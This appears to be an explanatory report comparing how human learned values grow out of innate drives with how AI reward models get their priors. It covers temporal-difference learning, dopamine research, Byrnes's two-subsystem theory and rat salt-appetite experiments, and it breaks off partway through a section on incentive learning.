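# Human learned values and AI reward models: where each gets its priors

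## Reward, value and prior: the terms of the comparison

People and many AI systems learn from evaluations of what they do, and in both cases whatever does the evaluating is largely a product of earlier learning. A pay rise doesn't directly meet a basic need, but it pleases the person who gets it because, over the years, money has been followed by food, comfort and other people's respect. A chatbot's answer gets a score from a reward model, a second neural network that turns an answer into a single number, and training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores reflect what the reward model learned from a huge quantity of text and a much smaller set of judgements about which of two answers is better.

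The vocabulary for comparing human learned values with AI reward models comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by trying things and receiving a number for the result. Its founders took many of their ideas from the psychology of animal learning, and neuroscientists have since borrowed some of them from reinforcement learning, so several of the words are used in more than one field. "Evaluator" is a safe general word for anything that scores behaviour during learning, such as hunger, a brain's learned estimate of how things are going, or a reward model.

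### Reward and value

A learner's policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model being trained, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

The reward function is whatever produces the signal that training treats as good or bad in itself. For a chess program, it can be one line of code that gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The learning procedure doesn't check this signal against any further standard, so a program with a foolish reward function learns the same way as a program with a sensible one, but becomes good at the wrong thing.

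Reward often comes late, which makes it a poor guide to the next move. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, so it can guide choices before the reward arrives. A chess position three moves from checkmate brings no reward but has a high value for the winning player. Unlike a reward, a value can be wrong, because the reward that follows may differ from the estimate.

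The critic is the part of a learner, in a brain or a program, that computes the value function. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, warn that researchers use "critic" both for the source of reward, which standard diagrams place outside the learner, and for the "adaptive critic" inside it, which estimates value. The second sense is the relevant one in discussions of brains.

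Psychologists have an older pair of terms for roughly the same division. A primary reinforcer is rewarding without any learning, as food is to a hungry animal. A secondary reinforcer, such as money, has become rewarding because it predicted other rewards. Singh and colleagues match the reward function to primary reinforcers and the value function to secondary ones. They use "primary" for any unlearned reward, including curiosity, which they hold evolution built in even though exploring does not directly meet a bodily need. Innate drives are the genetically specified systems that make certain states rewarding or aversive.

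Secondary reinforcers can form chains. A manager's hint about next year's budget predicts a payslip, the payslip predicts money, and money predicts dinner. How far these chains can extend is an open question. In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Herd proposes that what people call their values may be almost exactly values in the technical sense, estimates of future reward, which the critic attaches even to abstractions such as freedom. This is a hypothesis about people, not part of the technical definition of value.

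### The prediction error

The standard account of how value spreads from dinner to payslip needs one equation:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The learner has just moved from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. $V(s)$ is the value it had estimated for $s$, $V(s')$ is the value it estimates for $s'$, and $r$ is the reward, if any, that it received on the way. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes reward count for less the later it comes. So $r + \gamma V(s')$ is the reward the learner expects now, including what it has just received, and $V(s)$ is what it expected before the move. The prediction error, $\delta$ (delta), is the first quantity minus the second. It is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

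The error then corrects the earlier estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$$

Here $\alpha$ (alpha) is the learning rate, a fraction that sets how far a single surprise moves the estimate.

Suppose a learner reads a letter promising money, gets the money, and spends it on a meal worth 10 units of reward, and this sequence repeats. All values start at zero, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic short.

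| Time through | Error when the money arrives | Value of the letter afterwards | Error at the meal | Value of the money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2nd | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The first time through, the learner learns only from the meal. The second time, the arrival of the money produces an error of 4.5 without any reward. That error comes entirely from the difference between two estimates, which is how the equation represents secondary reinforcement. Many learners also use $\delta$ to adjust the policy, so the action that brought the money becomes more likely.

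After many repetitions both errors vanish, and a fully expected meal no longer teaches the learner anything. If the letter then turns up on a day when the learner expected nothing, the error is 0.9 × 9 − 0, or 8.1, at a moment with no food in it. That is the pay rise, near enough. (The equation describes learning. Whether the felt pleasure follows $\delta$ is a further claim.)

The learner valued the letter by moving its estimate for the letter towards its estimate for the money, which was itself still wrong at the time. It never compared the letter with the meal. Updating one value estimate from another instead of waiting for the final reward is called bootstrapping. It is fast, but a mistake about money becomes a mistake about letters. The real reward at the end of the chain stops these mistakes from piling up. If the meals stop coming, the error at that last step is 0 − 10, the value of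 the money drops by half at once, and the letter loses its value over the following rounds.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reward models

Developers make a pretrained language model by training a network to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. People wrote most of that text for other purposes, such as arguing, selling things or reviewing restaurants. In this phase, the network is scored only on how well it predicts, and nobody grades its output as helpful or harmful.

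Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on a smaller, more specialized set of data. It adjusts the network's existing weights, the numbers inside it, rather than resetting them, so much of what the network learned in pretraining survives. The base model is the language model that developers fine-tune into a reward model or a policy.

A reward model is a network, usually built from a language model, that is trained to score an AI's outputs. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common recipe, in which developers add a small layer that reduces the network's internal summary of a question and answer to one number. They then train the network on pairs of answers to the same question, one chosen and one rejected, so that the chosen answer scores higher. Paid labellers often do the choosing, but in other versions developers write criteria and have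 a model apply them. The score then serves as the reward in training the policy, as the game's result does for a chess program. For Lambert, the main difference is that developers fit the reward to human preferences instead of taking it from the environment.

The policy normally starts as a pretrained language model too. Pretraining can therefore affect the finished chatbot through both the policy, which produces the answers, and the reward model, which scores them.

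### Where a prior can sit

In this report, a prior is any tendency a learner or evaluator has before it sees a given body of data. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for a probability distribution. Whether a tendency counts as a prior depends on which data are meant. A forty-year-old's distaste for debt is a prior when they consider a new mortgage offer, but it is also a result of forty years of experience.

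In reinforcement learning, a prior can be built into the reward, the initial value estimates or the policy, and how long it lasts depends heavily on which one contains it.

Learning does not remove a prior that is built into the reward. Animals cannot measure the nutritional worth of most foods, so evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes instead. The liking for sweetness does harm where sugar is cheap, but eating more sweet meals will not correct it, because prediction errors are calculated from a reward that already includes the taste. Only something outside the learning process, such as natural selection or a programmer, can change the reward function.

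A prior in the value estimates fades with experience. If the value of money in the example had started at 20 instead of 0, the meals would still have brought it to 10. With a fixed target, each visit leaves a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the remaining error, so after $n$ visits $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the starting error is left. At a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$, that is about 35 per cent after ten visits and half a per cent after fifty. If the learner never visits a situation, its starting estimate for that situation does not change. This is strictly true only for a learner that keeps its values in a table. A neural network also adjusts its estimates for unvisited situations when it learns about similar ones, which helps correct them, but what counts as similar depends on how the network represents the situations, and that representation has its own starting point.

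A prior in the policy determines which actions the learner tries. Two learners with the same reward function and initial values may still end up behaving very differently because one never takes the action that would have led to reward. An action that is never taken gets no score, so nothing corrects the omission. If a chatbot's base model would produce an answer only once in a billion attempts, the reward model will in practice never score that answer.

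These locations are easier to separate in theory than in a person. A commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that someone who has never taken heroin does not want it, even though their reward system would respond to it strongly. The commenter attributed this refusal to a policy shaped by a lifetime of learning. Herd replied that the critic also plays a part, because a person who imagines withdrawal and thieving gives that prospect a very low value and so declines. The refusal would look the same on either account, so we should be cautious about inferring a prior's location from behaviour alone.

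### The question and the candidate answers

People and reward models both evaluate things their training didn't cover. Someone who is offered money for a kidney for the first time usually reacts within seconds, despite having no history of reward from selling kidneys. A reward model fine-tuned on comparisons of legal advice and recipes will also score an elegy if given one.

Many possible evaluators would agree on every case in the training data but disagree about a new one. Since the data cannot determine which of them is learned, something else must, and the problem is to find where it comes from. The natural test is to hold the training cases fixed, change one suspected source, and see whether the verdict on the new case changes. Researchers can do this with reward models by swapping the base model, but with people they mostly have to wait for a suitable change to happen on its own.

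"Training" here has to mean training as an evaluator. The comparisons contained no elegies for dogs, but the pretraining text surely did, and that text is one possible source of the prior.

A person's prior has three main possible sources. The genome may have specified a reaction to cases of this sort, or drives that the case happens to trigger. Culture may have supplied a ready-made verdict through stories, law, religion or a parent's expression. Or the person may have had an experience similar enough to generalise from, perhaps a bad one in a hospital. The last two overlap, since culture reaches a person only through experience.

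For a reward model the list is different:

- the authors of the pretraining text, whose habits of praise and blame the network learned to predict;
- the people who labelled the comparisons, whose taste in recipes may extend to elegies;
- the authors of any written principles, who may have had such a case in mind or may have chosen a word that happens to cover it;
- accidents of the base model, such as its random starting weights, the order in which the text arrived, or a design decision that nobody made with values in mind.

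Different people contributed to the first three in different ways, while the accidents express no one's values. A woman who posted on a gardening forum in 2011 and a contractor who ranked chatbot answers in 2025 have both contributed to the score, but only the contractor was judging anything for that purpose. A claim that "human priors" steer an AI could refer to either of them, or to the drives and upbringing that shaped both.

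A person's learned values and a reward model have similar origins but different roles. Both are learned, and both stand in for something more basic that is slow or difficult to consult. On the usual account, a person's learned values are a value function, which actual reward keeps correcting. A reward model is the reward function while the policy trains against it, and the policy's learning procedure treats its score as final. Some training programs also run a critic, a separate value function that estimates the reward model's future scores. The analogy "learned values are to a person as the reward model is to a chatbot" therefore holds for origin but not for role, and the definitions alone cannot settle which matters more for the priors that get through.

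## How learned values grow out of innate drives

The letter that promised money loses its value once the meals stop. While an old cue is losing value this way, a new cue can still gain value from it without any reward in the sequence, but eventually both lose all their value.

### A tone that borrows value from a light

Suppose an animal repeatedly sees a light and then gets food worth 1 unit of reward. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.2, and the delays are short enough to ignore discounting, so $\gamma$ is 1. Each pairing closes a fifth of the gap between V(light) and 1. After twenty pairings, V(light) is 0.99, which we can round to 1.

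The experimenter then starts playing a tone before the light and stops giving food afterward. Each round now produces two prediction errors. When the light comes on, the error is V(light) − V(tone), which corrects the value of the tone. When no food arrives, the error is 0 − V(light), which corrects the value of the light.

| Round | Error when the light comes on | V(tone) afterwards | Error when no food comes | V(light) afterwards |
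|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.32 | −0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.33 |
| 6 | −0.08 | 0.39 | −0.33 | 0.26 |
| 10 | −0.17 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.11 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

For four rounds the tone gains value although the animal has never had food after it. All of that value comes from the light, which is losing its own value at the same time. By the fifth round the two are level, and from then on the light drags the tone down. After $n$ rounds the tone is worth

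$$V_n(\text{tone}) = n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$$

This peaks at around $n = 1/\alpha$. For a slow learner, the peak is about 37 per cent ($1/e$) of the light's initial value, however long training continues.

While the tone keeps its value, it is a secondary reinforcer. If the animal pressed a lever elsewhere in the cage and the tone came on unexpectedly, the prediction error would be as high as 0.41, and the animal would press more. If the food had kept following the light, V(tone) would have climbed to 1 and stayed there. If the food had followed on a random half of the rounds, the values of both the tone and the light would have hovered around 0.5. Money is like this last case for most people, because they spend plenty of it on things that disappoint them but can still buy food with it.

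(A person who reads that a banknote is no longer legal tender doesn't need twenty refusals in shops to stop wanting it. The equation has no place for learning of that kind, and some of the trouble with the dopamine evidence below comes from animals that seem to do something similar.)

### Cues, tokens and scanners

Psychologists call the tone-then-light procedure second-order conditioning. It dates back to Pavlov's work with dogs, and it also works in insects. *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila* (2023) traces it to particular circuits in the fruit fly and compares it to television commercials that show a product next to a cartoon character children already like.

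The order of training matters, as the equation predicts. If the tone and the light are paired before the light means anything, V(light) is still 0, so the tone gains no value from it. *Preconditioned cues have no value* (Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum, 2017) tested this in rats by checking which cues the animals would work to turn on. The rats worked for a cue that had come directly before reward and for a second-order cue, but not for one that had only been paired with the light before the light acquired its value.

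Token experiments are a closer laboratory parallel to money. In a 1936 experiment described by DeFulio (2014), Wolfe gave chimpanzees repeated choices between yellow poker chips, which they could exchange for water, and black ones, which they could exchange for peanuts. Before the choices, Wolfe deprived them of either water or food for 16 hours, alternating between the two. This tested whether a chip has a value of its own or one that depends on the underlying need. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) include Wolfe's work among the studies in which chimpanzees associated a token with the value of the food and responded similarly to both. Some writers thought the chimpanzees were using the chips as symbols when they put them in a sort of vending machine, and took this as a sign of higher mental processes. Skinner was unimpressed and trained a rat to do much the same, according to a passage in the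 B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*.

Researchers now routinely use tokens in experiments. In *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes* (2026), primates earn green circles on a screen for correct choices and get water only when the circles fill a bar. The circles keep the animals working through trials that bring no water, though water always follows eventually.

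For people the evidence is thinner. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd cites a brain imaging study by Wake and Izuma (2017) that found a common response to money and social reward in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. This fits the idea that approval and money feed into the same critic, but it can't show how approval came to be rewarding. Herd says in the comments that a good deal of searching found no hard evidence that social approval is a primary reward rather than a learned one.

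### What dopamine neurons do

The best-known evidence for a prediction error in the brain comes from monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrain. In one task, a monkey touched a lever after a light came on and then received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired the burst at the light instead and no longer did so after the juice, which was now expected. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

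Those three results match a positive, a zero and a negative $\delta$. The timing is fairly exact, since juice that came half a second early or late set the neurons off again. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons behaved like this. Puffs of air to the hand or drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts.

Schultz and colleagues also ran the equation as a simulation, with one cue at time step 10, a second at step 20 and a reward of 1 at step 60. The error first appeared at the reward and ended up at the earlier cue, while the value of every step in between rose to 1. From this they predicted that after a monkey had been trained on two lights in a row, leaving out the second would make the neurons fire less when that light was due, even though no reward was due then.

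Testing whether dopamine firing causes learning, rather than just matching an equation, took experiments with optogenetics, a technique for switching chosen neurons on or off with light. In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) suppressed dopamine activity at the start of a cue that already predicted reward. This removed the error in the table's second column, so the tone never gained value and second-order conditioning was prevented. The experiment is one of the most direct tests of bootstrapping in a brain so far.

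### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Even so, the prediction-error reading of dopamine is more in doubt than it was ten years ago. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience but think the field is probably moving to a new framework. Dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the brain behave differently, and the activity of many does not resemble the prediction error $\delta$. Some respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value, although a signal of value errors alone should not change in that case. Dopamine also contributes to learning that involves no reward.

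In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), Sharpe and colleagues gave rats artificial pulses of dopamine during training. The rats learned that a cue led towards food and went to the food cup when it came on, but they would not work to turn the cue on. The pulses had helped them learn which events follow which, without making the cue itself valuable. In a second experiment, extra dopamine sped up a kind of overlearning that makes rats respond less, whereas a boost to value should have made them respond more. These findings are hard to reconcile with Maes's result, but they could both hold if dopamine is necessary for a cue to pass on its value but is not itself the value.

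Other researchers dispute the direction of learning in the standard account, in which an animal looks forward from a cue and corrects its forecast once per trial. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group of 19 had about 60 seconds between trials, and another group of 19 had about 600. The mice with the longer gaps learned in roughly 9 trials, the others in 94. Both groups needed about the same total time, so fitting in ten times as many trials did not speed up learning. The dopamine response to the tone showed the same pattern, appearing after 3.6 trials in the group with longer gaps and 36 in the other.

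The modeller picks $\alpha$ in the usual equation, and the equation does not predict that proportion. Burke and colleagues explain it with a retrospective model, in which a reward triggers learning about which cues came before it. The rounds in the table above therefore don't show how quickly learning happens in real time. If the same rule held for people, which nobody has shown, they would learn far more from each yearly bonus than from each daily coffee.

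Qian, Hennig and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards that weakened the link between a cue and its outcome. When the extra rewards came without warning, both the mice's licking and their dopamine response to the cue fell. When another cue signaled the extra rewards, neither changed. Qian and colleagues could explain this with temporal difference learning, the family of methods built on $\delta$, but not with the retrospective model. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that two cues that lead to the same reward may come to share a representation in the animal's brain, which would protect the original cue. Researchers also disagree about why dopamine climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found these ramps in mice only when the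 gaps between trials were short relative to the trials, which narrows the possible explanations but doesn't establish which is right.

The dispute over dopamine matters less for learned values than its heat might suggest. Cues take on value from other cues, and animals will work for them. These are facts about behaviour, and they would hold even if any particular theory of dopamine turned out to be wrong. Learning also starts from real rewards in the retrospective model, if anything more plainly than in the standard one. But the idea that the brain keeps a single running number for how well things are going does look doubtful. Schultz and colleagues recognised the problem in 1997. The neurons they recorded fired alike for apple and for juice, and they pointed out that an animal with only such a signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. A thirsty chimpanzee with only that signal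 would have no reason to prefer the yellow chips.

### Two subsystems and the predictors between them

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes the brain as making many such predictions rather than one. *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part of a longer series on brain-like AI, divides the brain by whether a part has to learn its job. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It starts life with more or less random connections, and its early outputs, such as a twitch, are useless. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It is mostly hardwired, and Byrnes compares its contents to the dull, specific rules in tax software. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another responds to a shortage of food by producing hunger, rewarding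 the cortex for finding something to eat, and cutting back on growth and fertility.

In reinforcement learning terms, the steering subsystem contains the reward function, and innate drives are its components. Byrnes thinks that a squirrel's cortex and a human's, although similar learning machines, learn different things in large part because they get different rewards.

The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A mouse runs when a dark blob expands in the upper part of its visual field, because such a blob is often a bird. The genome can't wire this response to particular cells in the visual cortex, since the cortex learns patterns after birth and the genome doesn't determine which cells will store which pattern. So the mouse has a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, which has a built-in detector for these blobs.

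The same difficulty is far worse for most things people care about. The concepts of debt and popularity are patterns in the learning subsystem, and the steering subsystem has no circuit that represents either of them. People still react to them emotionally, for example by flinching at a bill.

Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, that he calls thought assessors. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, explains how one might form in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone* (2025), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast:

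1. Something small, dark and fast skitters towards a child. The superior colliculus detects it and the child flinches. Some neurons in the hypothalamus are active whenever a flinch happens.
2. The flinch counts as negative reward, so the child learns to avoid whatever led to it. This is ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. The flinch also serves as a label. A group of cells in the amygdala, say, learns to predict it from whatever was going on elsewhere in the brain a moment earlier. Connections from cells that help the prediction get stronger, and the others fade.
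4. Among the helpful cells are some that represent spiders. These are active when the child sees a spider, and also when somebody says the word.
5. From then on, "there's a spider on your back" can set off the old reaction, with nothing in view.

Patel objected that nobody had ever trained the predictor on that sentence. Marblestone answered that the predictor and the reflex have different inputs. The reflex gets only what the superior colliculus can supply, such as size, contrast and speed. The predictor gets a whole learned model of the world, and it can generalise because the word "spider", the animal and a book about spiders are already close together in that model.

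One of the assessors predicts how good or bad things are overall and corresponds to the critic. The others predict particular reactions, such as tears, goosebumps or the taste of salt. Separate predictions for salt and water let a brain treat them differently according to need, which a single number would not allow. Fruit flies provide some support for this. Marblestone points out in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* that the flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which sends its signal to its own compartment of the fly's centre for associative learning.

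On Byrnes's account, a person's prior about a new case comes from both an innate drive, which determines the available reaction, and learned concepts, which determine which new things trigger it. For example, if two people have identical spider reflexes but only one knows the word "tarantula", they will react differently to a film called *Tarantula*.

### Laughter and birdsong

Marblestone's essay gives laughter as a gentler example. Many biologists think laughter evolved as a signal of play, a way for young animals to show that a swipe isn't an attack. Byrnes proposes a circuit in the hypothalamus that triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no other reason to think the danger is real. Researchers have found circuits of this sort in rats by tickling them. A baby laughs at tickling and peekaboo, and a laughter assessor learns to predict those occasions. As the child grows,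 the assessor receives more abstract material, until a social blunder in a sitcom has the same mixture of threat and safety as tickling. Each laugh also marks the situation as playful, which changes what the child learns next.

Nobody has tracked how a laughter assessor develops through childhood, but researchers have better measurements of how songbirds learn to sing. A young bird hears an older tutor, memorises the song, and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether the note it just sang was closer to the tutor's version or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal, and the bird performs the song as it has learned it so far.

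A young songbird has an innate urge to copy its tutor, but its genes can't contain the tutor's song. Its brain has to compute the reward by comparing its own singing with its memory of that song. On Byrnes's reading, the bird first learns something like an assessor of whether the two match, then uses it to train its singing. A reward can therefore have a learned component, which makes the boundary between reward function and value function less clear in a brain than in a textbook. If the bird has a bad tutor, the reward itself is wrong, and practice will bring its singing closer to the wrong song.

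### Sutskever's puzzle

In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, asked how a genome can attach reward to things that no sensor detects, such as social standing. It is easy to see how evolution could make people like the smell of food, because a smell is a chemical, the nose has sensors for it, and a genome can specify a connection from those sensors to the dopamine neurons. But people also care a great deal about their standing with others. To know that a colleague has just snubbed you, your brain has to piece together tone of voice, rank, history and what was said last week. That computation occupies a large part of the cortex, and the genome must somehow attach reward to its result. Evolution also seems to have achieved this quickly, since the more sophisticated social desires are probably recent.

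Sutskever suggested, without believing it, that evolution might have wired reward to locations in the brain, because brain regions sit in roughly the same place from person to person. Activity in cells at certain coordinates would then count as good. But in children who have had half of their brain removed, the regions all move into the remaining hemisphere, so the coordinates would be wrong. Patel added that another sense takes over the visual cortex in people born blind, and that it would be surprising if they didn't want to be liked.

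On the same podcast a month later, Marblestone took Byrnes's theory to be the answer. In that theory, the genome only has to specify a few crude detectors that respond on some of the right occasions, and a predictor that learns where the concept is represented. Marblestone imagined misdescribing the ideas of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, while LeCun was listening. The genome encodes nothing about LeCun or podcasts. But if the steering subsystem can innately detect rough signs of friendliness and rank, perhaps in faces and voices, the predictor can learn which cells help to predict those signs. Those are the cells that matter for social standing, wherever in the cortex they are. A child with one hemisphere would learn the same connection from cells in a different location.

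A model from vision research shows how a crude detector, which a genome could easily specify, can lead to a sophisticated concept. In an *Asterisk* essay, Marblestone describes a 2012 paper by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, which starts with a detector for "mover" events, when one thing in view makes another thing move. Hands usually cause these events, so the detector can supply training labels for learning what hands look like. If the learner also has an innate tendency to attend to faces, it can assume that eyes mostly point at hands and use this to work out which way a face is looking. Other researchers add that a child who can follow a gaze can attend to what its carer attends to, which helps with imitation and eventually with understanding other minds.

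This is a computational model, though, so it shows that learning can happen this way, but not whether infants do learn this way. Gaze also differs from status in that where someone is looking is a fact about the scene, so a wrong guess will become apparent. It's much less clear what would correct a child's idea of status if the innate signs of it were poor.

Marblestone calls the whole proposal very speculative, but there is decent circumstantial evidence for it. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions held many special-purpose rules. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and company more attractive afterwards, so at least one social drive seems to be located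 in the steering subsystem. Loneliness is much simpler than social standing, though, and nobody has found the innate detectors for rank that the answer to Sutskever requires, or observed a thought assessor for shame forming in anyone.

Another possibility is that the genome specifies no drive for approval or social standing. Babies get milk, warmth and rescue from people who are pleased with them, so they may learn to value approval because it predicts those things, and later standing because it predicts approval. Sutskever finds this hard to square with how reliably people care about such things, including people with all kinds of mental and emotional difficulties. Byrnes notes that some high-functioning sociopaths understand the world very well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts, which they should have acquired if ordinary learning from milk and warmth were enough. Extinction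 could in principle settle the question, since a purely learned liking for approval should fade once approval stops bringing other rewards, but in practice approval nearly always brings some.

### Preferences for freedom, and for working code

Herd's proposal that people's values are outputs of the critic goes further up the chain than any of this evidence. In its strongest version, someone who values freedom has a learned representation of freedom that triggers dopamine release when active, as the light did in the monkeys. Herd also counts everyday goals as preferences. A programmer who wants to finish a function because the program needs it has attached value to a subgoal, and for Herd there may be no sharp line between that and a cherished principle.

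The idea is attractive because it explains how people pursue long-term goals. People usually look a few steps ahead and judge how good things would be at that point, rather than planning all the way to food or warmth. This requires a critic that can assign value to abstractions. Herd credits the neuroscientist Read Montague with the same thought, that the human superpower is the ability to treat almost anything as a source of reward.

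Herd argues that a brain that gets dopamine from the thought of freedom would not necessarily think about freedom all day, because a critic can learn to tell an idle image from a plan that will probably work. Rats learn a comparable distinction when a red light means food unless a blue light comes on with it.

The claim that the critic evaluates abstract ideas is an extrapolation, as Herd acknowledges. Most of the good data come from animals that predict a simple reward a few seconds ahead. Animals can't be asked about abstract ideas, and surgeons put electrodes into human brains only where treatment requires it. The most suggestive animal result is that monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to advance information about a coming drink even when the information can't change the drink, so knowing, which is fairly abstract, seems to count as a reward. For people there are clinical stories, such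 as one Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. A planner with no critic would be expected to behave roughly this way, though this is a single case told from memory.

A commenter on Herd's essay argued that a critic doesn't start out knowing what leads to what, so evolution has to guide a young animal in stages, with small rewards for things that tend to lead somewhere useful. The animal is meant to outgrow these early rewards. If so, the critic at any given age contains many temporary values, and reading a person's values directly from it would mistake some of these for lasting ones.

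Herd's essay does not address a further problem with the worked example. A value that rests only on other values should decay, yet people have kept valuing freedom through decades in which doing so brought them only imprisonment. Perhaps their estimate of freedom's value survives because they so seldom get to test it. Or freedom may always have been fairly close to a primary reward, since being held down is unpleasant from birth and a fairly simple thought assessor could connect a cell door with being held down.

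## How much control innate drives keep over adult values

One common view is that a few drives, such as hunger, thirst, pain and sex, get learning started, and that learned values later become independent of them. An adult's love of freedom, for example, may have begun with food and warmth but no longer depends on them. This view could be wrong about how few the drives are, about whether adult values become independent of them, or about both. If adult values do become independent, an adult's priors about a new case come almost entirely from culture and experience. If they don't, innate drives still supply part of those priors, even late in life.

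### A learned disgust that vanished overnight

Researchers can test the second claim by suddenly changing an animal's need and checking whether a learned value changes before the animal has had any chance to relearn it. Salt suits this test because an experimenter can give a rat a need for sodium that it has never felt before. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) notes that laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium.

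In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the cage wall, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube in the rat's mouth delivered sugar water. After another, the tube delivered water about three times as salty as seawater, which rats find disgusting. Nothing followed a third lever. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

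One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they brought out the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had only ever found the taste of strong salt unpleasant. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them excitable. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, they partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test day.

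A reward function that takes account of bodily need explains part of this. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models salt appetite with a drive that tracks how far the body is from balance. In the simplest version, an event's reward is the distance it removes:

$$r = |H_{\text{before}} - H^*| - |H_{\text{after}} - H^*|$$

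Here $H$ is the body's sodium level and $H^*$ is the ideal level. The same innate rule can make a mouthful of salt water rewarding or punishing, depending on $H$. Suppose $H^*$ is 10 and the mouthful adds 3. A rat already at 10 overshoots by 3, so its reward is −3. A rat at 5 ends up 3 closer to the ideal, so its reward is +3.

The rule explains why the taste becomes pleasant, but not why the lever does. A critic trained at level 10 would have stored a value of about −3 for the lever. With a learning rate of 0.2, it would need four rewarding mouthfuls to raise that value above zero, and the rats had none. They must also have stored that the lever predicts salt, then re-evaluated the salt under the new need.

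Robinson and Berridge describe the switch with the model from Zhang and colleagues, which adjusts the learned value at the moment the animal meets the cue:

$$\tilde V(s) = (r + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s')$$

In this formula, $r$ is the remembered reward and $\kappa$ (kappa) is the current state of the brain's motivational circuits. When $\kappa$ is 1, its logarithm is zero, so the old value doesn't change. A large enough $\kappa$ turns −3 into a positive number. The adjustment has to depend on what each cue predicts, because applying the same term to every cue would have made the third lever attractive too. Robinson and Berridge therefore give an important role to the rat's memory of the salty taste itself.

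In *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, Byrnes explains the result with his two subsystems. The learned part of the brain predicted on both days that salt was about to arrive, but the hypothalamus and brainstem responded differently because the body's state had changed. He also considers whether the rats had learned a general rule about salt long before the experiment, since ordinary rats may sometimes be slightly short of salt and their feed is slightly salty. Byrnes doesn't favour this explanation but thinks it is worth checking. If it is wrong, a need new to the animals immediately overturned a well-trained aversion, which innate drives couldn't do if they only started the learning process.

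### What a rat has to taste again

Other experiments show that the salt result does not always hold. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues at Cambridge found that when an animal's needs change, it often values a learned goal as before until it has tried the reward in its new state. They call this trying-out "incentive learning".

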